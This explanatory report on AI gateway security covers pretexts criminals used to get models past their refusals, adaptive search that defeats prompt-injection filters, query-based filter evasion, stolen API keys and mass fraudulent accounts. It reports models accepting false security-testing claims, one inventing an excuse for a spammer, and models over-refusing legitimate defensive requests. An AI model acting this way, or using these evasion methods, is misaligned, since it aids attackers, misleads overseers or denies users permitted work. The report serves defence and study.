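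In another case, a man was sending "account update" e-mails to millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had no account with him. He replied that the addresses came from a social site he used to run. The model accepted this, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", and invented an explanation for why some of the address lists carried other companies' names.

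Claims of security testing also worked well. Many users said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, where players break into systems set up for the purpose, or in a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One operator who mentioned capture-the-flag was trying to watch live surveillance cameras without an account. Others wrote their claim into the tool's memory, which it reads in later sessions. One fraud operator wrote in the memory file that every target was "pre-approved", and so didn't need to repeat the claim.

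The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that automates break-ins, avoided suspicion by using neutral verbs in their instructions instead of openly hostile ones. They also divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents so that no single request looked like an attack. Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused.

Models sometimes asked for proof of authorisation. When one user wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written description of what the company had authorised. But the same user could be treated very differently in different sessions. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website for a Brazilian operator, but in other sessions it helped with password attacks after the operator briefly claimed to own the site. Another user switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and that model did the work.

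Google has seen similar pretexts used against its own model, Gemini. In November 2025, it described an attacker who asked Gemini for weaknesses in a compromised system and was refused. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, got useful help, and kept using the same story for several weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a group Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while looking for flaws in routers and other devices. Because these reports don't depend on criminals exposing their own files, they independently support Talos's finding that attackers use simple pretexts.

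How often such pretexts succeed is unknown, and the Talos study can't provide a success rate because it gives no total for requests or refusals. Encoding was absent from this sample but isn't necessarily rare elsewhere. People who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than other attackers, and those who use clever encodings may be better at hiding their files. The study covered safeguards in models and coding tools, not company gateways, which receive the same ambiguous text but can usually link it to the employee who sent it.

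Talos had trouble telling criminals from legitimate testers. One set of files listed the systems that a real bug bounty programme allowed outsiders to test, and the files' owner was apparently an honest researcher. The Brazilian operator was harder to judge. That operator's files included a report attributed to a security company, but the operator also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. A filter usually has far less information than these analysts, who could read whole sessions and examine the resulting tools.

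### Why a stricter rule doesn't settle it

An operator worried about such requests might lower the filter's threshold. The requests and scores in the following table are invented, and the guard model blocks any request that scores at or above the threshold.

| Request | Sender | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does this malware hide from our antivirus software? | malware analyst | 0.85 | blocked | blocked |
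| Which of our servers are open to the exploit announced today? | security engineer | 0.65 | passes | blocked |
| What made this phishing e-mail so convincing? | staff trainer | 0.55 | passes | blocked |
| Which software versions are these servers running? | system administrator | 0.15 | passes | passes |
| Which software versions are these servers running? | intruder | 0.15 | passes | passes |

The stricter threshold blocks two more employees who are trying to protect the company, and the intruder still gets an answer. Stopping the intruder would require a threshold of 0.15, which would also block the administrator and probably many ordinary IT questions. Security staff need to mention exploits and malware in their work, while a careful attacker can avoid those words.

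In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused or deflected 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The models refused none of the requests about reading logs.

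Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the percentages imply that they compared about 5% of the requests with all the others, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap. Individual words also predicted refusals poorly. A classifier given only embeddings of the requests ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. This fell to 57% when the only inputs were the presence of attack-related words and claims of authority, and guessing would give 50%. The models seem to have reacted to the subject as a whole, so an operator couldn't fix the problem by removing a few words from a list.

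Claiming authority made the models more likely to refuse these students' requests. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned being on the defending team or having authorisation, and 11.6% of the others. Removing the claims from the first group lowered its refusal rate to 13.7%.

That seems to contradict Talos's finding that criminals got help by making such claims. But the competition requests were single messages to older models, while the criminals could argue with newer ones over long sessions. Both results point to the same weakness, which is that an honest tester and a criminal can type the same claim. Accepting the claim therefore helps the criminal, while treating it as suspicious obstructs the tester.

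A filter could ignore the stated purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models treated two requests for identical actions differently only because of their opening words. They propose judging a request's technical substance by five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

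For example, a request to make a program start automatically on Windows is common and fairly low in risk. The same request for a certain type of network device is rarer, takes more expertise and could do more harm. A policy might therefore allow the first and refuse the second. A false story no longer helps the attacker under this scheme.

A true claim no longer helps the defender either, and someone still has to decide what to do with requests that are both useful and dangerous. The framework is also not yet a working filter. Experts labelled the examples by hand and sometimes disagreed, and the framework judges one request at a time. Linder and colleagues suggest combining it with wider access for users whose identity the vendor has checked.

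### Verifying authority outside the text

Wybitul proposes that the vendor refuse sensitive categories of request by default and unlock each category for users who prove their identity or qualifications. An identity check might be enough for moderately risky material, while the riskiest might require a professional certificate, such as one for handling dangerous pathogens.

If the vendor asks for verification only when it would otherwise refuse a request, legitimate users lose nothing, because those who decline the check are refused as before. Requiring it for requests that now pass would stop more attackers but inconvenience the legitimate users who send them. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user.

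Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes of this type for security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two. Each tier relaxes the vendor's safeguards for certain work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools |
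| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates and evidence of recent client work. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic checks applicants' identities and past work but relies largely on their word about individual tests. For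 Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together.

Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic bans some activities in all tiers, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns that its filters may still block permitted work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and only Daybreak Red relaxes them. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security testing that OpenAI announced in November 2026, requires further approval. OpenAI also trained that model to be more cautious about users' intent, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), so the model still assesses the text of requests from vetted customers.

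The vendors grant particular workspaces, projects or staff roles access to these models, so a company whose gateway sends everyone's requests through one vendor account needs a separate route for approved staff. That route may also need a looser content policy, or the gateway's own guard model will block requests that the vendor would now allow. Neither programme lets a company simply pass its access on to customers.

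Trusted access programmes considerably reduce users' privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who apply to OpenAI go through a government ID check run by the company Persona, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device. They must then log in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires participants, except some organisations, to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Security work can involve a client's secrets or unfixed flaws, so data retention is riskier for these users than for most. Wybitul warns that any system linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

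Some legitimate users can't get access at all. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and independent testers can't apply for Anthropic's or OpenAI's red-team tier as individuals. Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks but was taking longer in late 2026 because of high demand. OpenAI says its support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it. It also says it removed some individual users' access because of its own technical error, and that they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics? (2026)* raises the concern that when access to a model is closed, its value to defenders depends on the vendor's private decisions about whom to admit.

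Vetting does not keep every attacker out either. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A verified employee can turn malicious, and an outsider can steal an approved account, which is why both companies have tightened their login rules. Some of the criminals in Talos's study already appeared to be using stolen company accounts, according to Axios.

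Identity checks also don't establish whether a verified tester has permission to attack a particular system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, comes closer to checking for permission with an AI agent that carries out break-in tests. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the agent tests a public website only after the customer has proved control of it, so a claim of ownership like those in Talos's logs would not be enough. The customer proves control by adding a code to the domain's public address records or placing a file containing a code on the web server.

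This check has gaps too. A hired tester may have the owner's permission but no control over the domain, so AWS lets such customers request manual approval by explaining in writing why they are authorised. A code in the address records proves control of the domain name, but the server behind it may belong to a hosting company and serve other customers. The check also can't be applied to requests that don't name a system, such as a question about how a piece of malware hides.

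## How attackers search for a request that passes

An attacker usually can't tell in advance which altered text a filter will misclassify or which pretext will get an answer. They can find out by sending requests and revising them based on the responses. One request that passes may be enough, since a static policy will normally let it through again.

### Small chances over many tries

Suppose each request has the same probability $p$ of getting past the gateway, whatever happened to the requests before it. All $k$ requests then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one passes is

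$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If a filter misses 0.5% of attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting a request through within 139 tries. If the operator cuts the miss rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. A program can easily make the extra tries, which would be a lot of work for a person.

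A rate limit leaves the formula unchanged and only slows the attacker down. At ten requests a day, 1,000 tries take more than three months. A limit on failures protects better because it caps $k$. If the gateway suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker facing the 0.5% filter has about a 10% chance of getting a request through first. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 63%.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but in real tests the success rate often grows more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success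 rate of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula would give nearly 100%. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. These tests measured models rather than gateway filters, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

The gap is likely because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance per try on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average chance per try is 5%, so the formula predicts success on 99% of tasks after 100 tries, but the true figure cannot exceed 50%. Variation between tasks always makes the true figure lower than the formula's prediction, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$.

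The type of attack also affects how quickly repeated attempts succeed. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) drew many answers from models and counted how often at least one was harmful. Success grew slowly, as a polynomial in the number of answers, but grew exponentially when they added an adversarial injection to the prompt.

### What each reply tells the attacker

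The formula describes an attacker who learns nothing from failure. An adaptive attacker sends a request, observes the reply, scores how close the request came to succeeding, then revises it and repeats the process. This can be done by a person or by a program that uses a language model to write each new version. How quickly the attacker makes progress depends on what information comes back.

| What the attacker receives | What it reveals |
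|---|---|
| Allow or block | whether this exact request passed |
| The reason for a block | which part of the request to change |
| The filter's score | whether a change helped, even if the request is still blocked |
| The model's answer or actions | whether a request that passed still achieves its purpose |
| A copy of the filter | which changes would help, without sending anything to the gateway |

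A filter that reveals its score lets an attacker work out a request that passes one part at a time, like a combination lock whose dials each click at the correct digit. A lock with three dials has 1,000 settings, and someone who learns only whether it opened may have to try them all, but with the clicks 30 tries are enough.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much an attacker's success depends on making more than one attempt. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked and defended in every combination across 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender had to keep a password secret, and in another it had to judge a research paper without accepting forged reviewer scores. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender treated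 each round as a new conversation.

In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the battles against Claude and GPT and in 1% of those against Gemini, so a benchmark that stopped there would have rated all three models as almost perfectly safe. Within 15 rounds, attackers had succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the battles ended. The abstract on the ICML site gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

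More tries alone would have produced some of that increase, so Jain and colleagues also ran a control on three scenarios, with up to 15 tries per battle. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker without that record won none of 36, so success in those scenarios depended on learning from earlier attempts.

Memory helped defenders too. In a separate control, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that kept no memory between rounds and 17 of 54 against defenders that kept the conversation history. An attacker can often remove that advantage by opening a new session.

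Attackers could also look for weak spots that the averages hide. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, Claude revealed the secret in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT and 3 for Gemini. In the forged-score scenario, Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT in 1 and Claude in none. The benchmark put no separate filter in front of the defenders, so its percentages don't transfer to gateways. However, a gateway that serves many models does let attackers choose which model's weaknesses to target.

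Cisco found a similar gap between single messages and longer exchanges in 15 closed models from five companies. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 8% to 88% of the time.

### Learning a filter's weak points from its verdicts

Research on spam filters showed two decades ago that an attacker can learn a lot from verdicts alone. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who sends messages to a test account and sees only which ones the filter blocks. Every change to the original advertisement makes it less persuasive, so the spammer wants the message that passes with the least change. Let $c(x)=1$ mean that the filter blocks message $x$, let $c(x)=0$ mean that it allows it, and let $a(x)$ be the cost of the changes. The lowest cost the spammer can achieve is

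$$\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x).$$

Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages a spammer needs to get close to this minimum. They studied linear filters, which add up the weights of a message's words and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. Near the threshold, a single word can change the verdict, so the spammer can learn about that word from the filter's reply. Lowd and Meek proved that if all word changes count equally, the spammer can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

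The spammer can do this without reconstructing the filter, which is a much harder task. In the same setting, even working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the evasion result to a wider family of filters, including some that can't be efficiently reconstructed from queries.

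Some policies resist this search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows exactly two messages. A spammer who knows one can find the other only by luck or an exponentially long search. A short list of approved commands resists the search in the same way.

To test the theory, Lowd and Meek trained two common types of spam filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. In the median run, it got its message past the naive Bayes filter by changing 23 words and past the maximum-entropy filter by changing 10, after sending 261,000 and 119,000 test messages. When the spammer used only the 1,000 most common words, it needed about 25,000 and 10,000 test messages and had to make a few more changes. These medians exclude the 16% and 28% of runs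 in which the spammer never found a starting point.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, measured how much the feedback helped a spammer. The spammer looked for harmless words that, when added to blocked spam messages, would get half of them through the filter.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Informed guesses, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
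| Quick search | 59 words after 3,083 tests | 20 words after 4,262 tests |
| Thorough search | 29 words after 61,982 tests | 9 words after 68,987 tests |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody was attacking it, and it also did better when the spammer could only guess. But it gave some words very large weights, and it was the easier filter to beat once the spammer could run tests. An operator who compares guard models only on ordinary traffic or old attacks could likewise choose the wrong one.

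Lowd and Meek also considered giving the spammer unreliable replies. If a filter deliberately gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a spammer who sends each test three times and takes the majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The defence therefore roughly triples the spammer's work, but it also makes the filter misclassify more of everyone's mail.

Whether a search is worth the effort depends on what the attacker can do with the result. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million e-mails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By that reasoning, a filter that many companies share is a better target than one company's own, because a request found in a single search can work against all of them.

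Guard models don't simply add up word weights, so the theorems don't cover them. But experiments provide evidence that attackers can also search for requests that pass these models.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) describes the broadest such experiment. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

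The team used four search methods and chose the ones it expected to work best against each defence. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes should help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores of its own attempts. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model write variations on them. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

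Eight of the defences, including all four filters, were tested against prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated office where an AI agent reads messages and uses tools. The following results cover seven of the eight, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. "Fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard template. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median includes only scenarios where it succeeded.

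| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
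| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it still takes the same actions. The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% in AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%.

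The other four defences, each tested separately, did no better. RPO, which adds an optimised warning to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks produced by reinforcement learning and 96% of those produced by the gradient method. Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on examples of attacks, failed every time. Data Sentinel checks whether outside text distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the attackers got past it in every case.

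PIGuard was the most effective filter, but the search still got past it in 71% of scenarios. The other three failed in 90% or more. They did raise the median number of queries the search needed, from 13 to between 21 and 46. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, and adding PIGuard cut the search's success rate on it from 75% to 49%. The fixed attack template never worked on that model, even with no defence, so a test that used only the template would have missed the vulnerability.

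Nasr and colleagues don't give false positive rates for the filters. The closest measure is the last column of the table, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished when nobody was attacking. Protect AI and PIGuard cut this from 74% to 39%, so PIGuard's better resistance came with a large loss of ordinary work. PromptGuard barely lowered the share, but it also stopped almost no attacks. The drop in completed tasks can be larger than a filter's false positive rate, because an agent may read many texts during one task. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts and a task involves five of them, about 41% of tasks will have at least one false alarm.

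Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions and contained nothing openly hostile. According to the paper, the filters could not have flagged such text without many more false alarms. By trial and error, the search had produced the kind of ambiguous wording that Talos found in criminals' logs.

Together, the human participants beat every challenge in the contest. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attacked only once. The best single participant succeeded in 75%. Most individual submissions failed. Against PromptGuard, for example, 1% to 24% succeeded, depending on the model behind it.

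Several choices in the study favoured the attacker. The team assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and, for some attacks, knew how the defence worked, because it wanted to know whether a defence could fail rather than how much an attack would cost. In the attacks on filters, the search received both the verdict and the confidence score, but a gateway can withhold the score. An attacker who plants text in a web page may not even see the verdict. The tests also differed between defences, so the results can't be used to rank all twelve defences.

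The study describes filters as "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy" because they are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. That fits the evidence better than calling filters worthless, because the attackers in the study had skill, time and feedback, and many real attackers lack at least one of these.

Other tests with adaptive attackers had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In a later Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026).

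### How developers test their own defences

Testing a defence on a fixed list of known attacks shows only how it handles that list. Some developers now also try adaptive attacks, and the results depend heavily on what "adaptive" means. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an eight-billion-parameter model that deletes injected instructions from outside material before the main model reads it. The filter reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and lowered ordinary performance by about one percentage point.

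The team then wrote attacks aimed specifically at DataFilter, including some that addressed it by name. These succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, compared with 16% to 78% without the filter. But attacks from the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues had used succeeded against DataFilter 83% of the time. The handwritten attacks drew on knowledge of the defence but were prepared in advance, while the search could use each failed attempt to improve later ones.

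Wang and colleagues report both results and say that DataFilter can't stop strong attacks of the second kind. They call an attacker with full knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case. DataFilter still did better than the other defences in that comparison, which failed 93% to 99% of the time. It also didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

Published scores for commercial models come from both kinds of test. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, with a 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic published for a browser agent before its safeguards engaged. OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks, while Anthropic's rate comes from an attacker that adapted in real time, so the difference between them is weak evidence of which product is safer.

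Newer models resist adaptive attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios when it used Opus 5. In Gray Swan's broader test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves room for a small risk. If $n$ independent tries all fail, the chance of success per try is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that limit is 2.3%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wrote that 6,000 failed attempts in another test couldn't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. Even for attackers no better than those in that test, 6,000 failures are compatible with a 0.05% chance of success per try, which would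 give a 39% chance of at least one success over 1,000 tries.

### The flags a search leaves behind

Nasr and colleagues avoided guiding their search by success or failure alone, because that would have made it little better than random guessing. However, in February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* showed that allow-or-block replies were enough to defeat some of the strongest classifiers in commercial use, though the attack also produced many flagged requests. Operators therefore cannot rely on hiding everything except the verdict to stop a search.

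Those flags are the main weakness of searching through someone else's gateway. At a 0.5% chance per try, an attacker who guesses blindly has an average of 199 requests blocked before one passes. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* describes a 2025 contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 28 failures for each success. An operator who looks at requests together may notice such a run of failures even if each request seems unimportant alone.

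Not every failed attempt is flagged. If the filter passes a request but the model refuses it or ignores the injection, the gateway may record an ordinary exchange. An attacker can also test requests on a private copy of a published guard model and send the gateway only one that passes. Hackett and colleagues' results with Azure suggest that what an attacker learns from one filter can help against another, but not reliably.

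Jain and colleagues measured how well finished attacks carry over between models. They saved the messages from 62 successful battles and sent them again unchanged. The saved attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they were developed against and in 12% against a different model. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

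Attackers can also share a request that works more than once. The account of the person who found it may have hundreds of flags, but a recipient can send the same request from an account with none.

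## Getting past identity, quota and tool rules

A gateway also enforces an access policy, which defines the models and tools each identity may call, with what data, and how often. An identity can be a person, an application or an AI agent. The gateway identifies each one by a credential such as an API key, a secret string sent with each request.

Suppose a company lets its accounts agent read invoices and make up to 50 payments a day, while its helpdesk assistant has no access to the payment tool. If an attacker gets the helpdesk assistant to request a payment, the gateway compares the assistant's key with the name of the tool and refuses, however the request is worded. Repeated attempts will all fail unless the gateway has a bug, whereas an attacker who keeps trying will probably get past a filter that misses 0.5% of attempts.

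Rules about data are weaker because the gateway often has to inspect the text for, say, customer records, and that inspection can fail as any content filter can. Tool rules can also leave gaps. An agent that can't call the payment tool but can control a web browser might pay through the bank's website.

Rewording a request won't get an attacker past a sound access rule, so they have to use an identity the rule allows, spread requests over many identities, find a route that doesn't go through a gateway, or mislead an agent that already has permission.

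### Stolen keys

A thief can use a valid key as easily as its owner can. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases, investigated by its security firm Mandiant, in which intruders used companies' paid access to AI models. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some victims and reached $1 million in total at others before anyone revoked the access. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that intruders in one case made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. In another case, a reseller left a victim with almost $1 million in costs while charging customers about $60 a month for unlimited use.

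Some of the credentials came from public code repositories and others from published apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that developers had left inside. The criminal's group also stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors, so a company can lose a key without anyone breaking into its own systems. The criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks of attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain.

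Thieves can also take keys from the gateway. Microsoft (2026) found that the intruder in the LiteLLM gateway attack mentioned earlier copied database records that can hold vendor keys and the "virtual" keys that the gateway issues to its own users. A vendor key lets a thief call the vendor directly, where the gateway's rules don't apply, while a virtual key works only through the gateway and only for the models, tools and budget assigned to it.

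The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key gives access to. A thief can't run a language model with a key that works only for maps. In an example from KPMG, thieves used the Google Cloud key of a three-person development team in Mexico to run up more than $82,000 in Gemini charges in 48 hours. The team normally paid $180 a month, so its daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold. A default setting reportedly added to the problem, because it could give old keys for services such as Maps access to Gemini as well.

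Spending caps and expiry dates also limit the loss. If a key has a daily cap of $c$, expires $T_e$ days after the theft, and would otherwise work until its owner revokes it after $T_r$ days, the thief can spend at most

$$c\cdot\min(T_e,T_r).$$

With a cap of $200 a day, three weeks of undetected use could cost $4,200, but a key that expires after one day would limit the loss to $200.

A cap on each account fails if the thief can create new credentials. Sugue describes an intruder who avoided controls by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people) while watching the victim's bill. The operator also needs a cap on the company's total use and tight control over who can create accounts.

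A spending cap may not prevent the harm a thief can do with a stolen key, because three weeks of using the model for break-ins might cost less than a busy developer's ordinary usage. Making keys expire sooner could matter more in such a case. But every application must then fetch new keys automatically, and the applications stop working if the service that issues the keys is down for long.

### Routes that skip the gateway

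A gateway can apply its rules only to requests that pass through it. In the break-ins Google describes, the attackers bypassed companies' chatbots and reached the models behind them with keys or cloud login tokens. According to Sugue, several victims had never activated their cloud provider's AI services, so the intruders activated them. A company in that position may not have a gateway. If it does, the gateway's log shows nothing unusual because the traffic never reached the gateway.

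Employees can also bypass the gateway without meaning harm, for example by putting a personal vendor key in a test script. A company can prevent much of this by blocking connections from its network to model vendors unless they go through the gateway. In its cloud accounts, it can allow only the gateway's identity to call models and only a few administrators to activate them.

A firewall on the company's network can't stop an outsider who has a vendor key. To stop them, the company has to revoke the key or, if the vendor allows it, restrict the key to the gateway's network address. Microsoft also recommends blocking all outbound connections from the gateway's machine except those it needs, which makes it harder for an intruder there to send stolen keys elsewhere.

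Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident. In a company that doesn't use these services, this rule should cause few false alarms, because the normal number of activations is zero.

### One actor with thousands of accounts

A limit on each account does little against someone who can open more accounts. If each account can send $q$ requests a day, $n$ accounts can send $nq$.

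In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude and didn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

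The companies got access through resellers that use large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

The February totals work out to about 670 exchanges per account over the whole period. Anthropic's September report on misuse gives enough detail about three later campaigns to estimate a daily average.

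| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |

These averages are rough, and some accounts were probably much busier than others. Still, a daily limit low enough to stop the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account would also stop many ordinary users. Even at Alibaba's peak, each account averaged only one exchange every 100 seconds.

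The accounts were detectable because of what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says that request metadata, the technical details sent with a request, led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

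Another sign was the repetition of similar prompts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If an operator can't link the accounts, each one's history may look normal.

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when its article appeared. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation against all three companies in a joint advisory, which also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. For an operator, whether one actor controlled the accounts matters more than which company was behind them, and shared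 payments and timing are direct evidence of common control. The totals cover only the accounts that Anthropic found.

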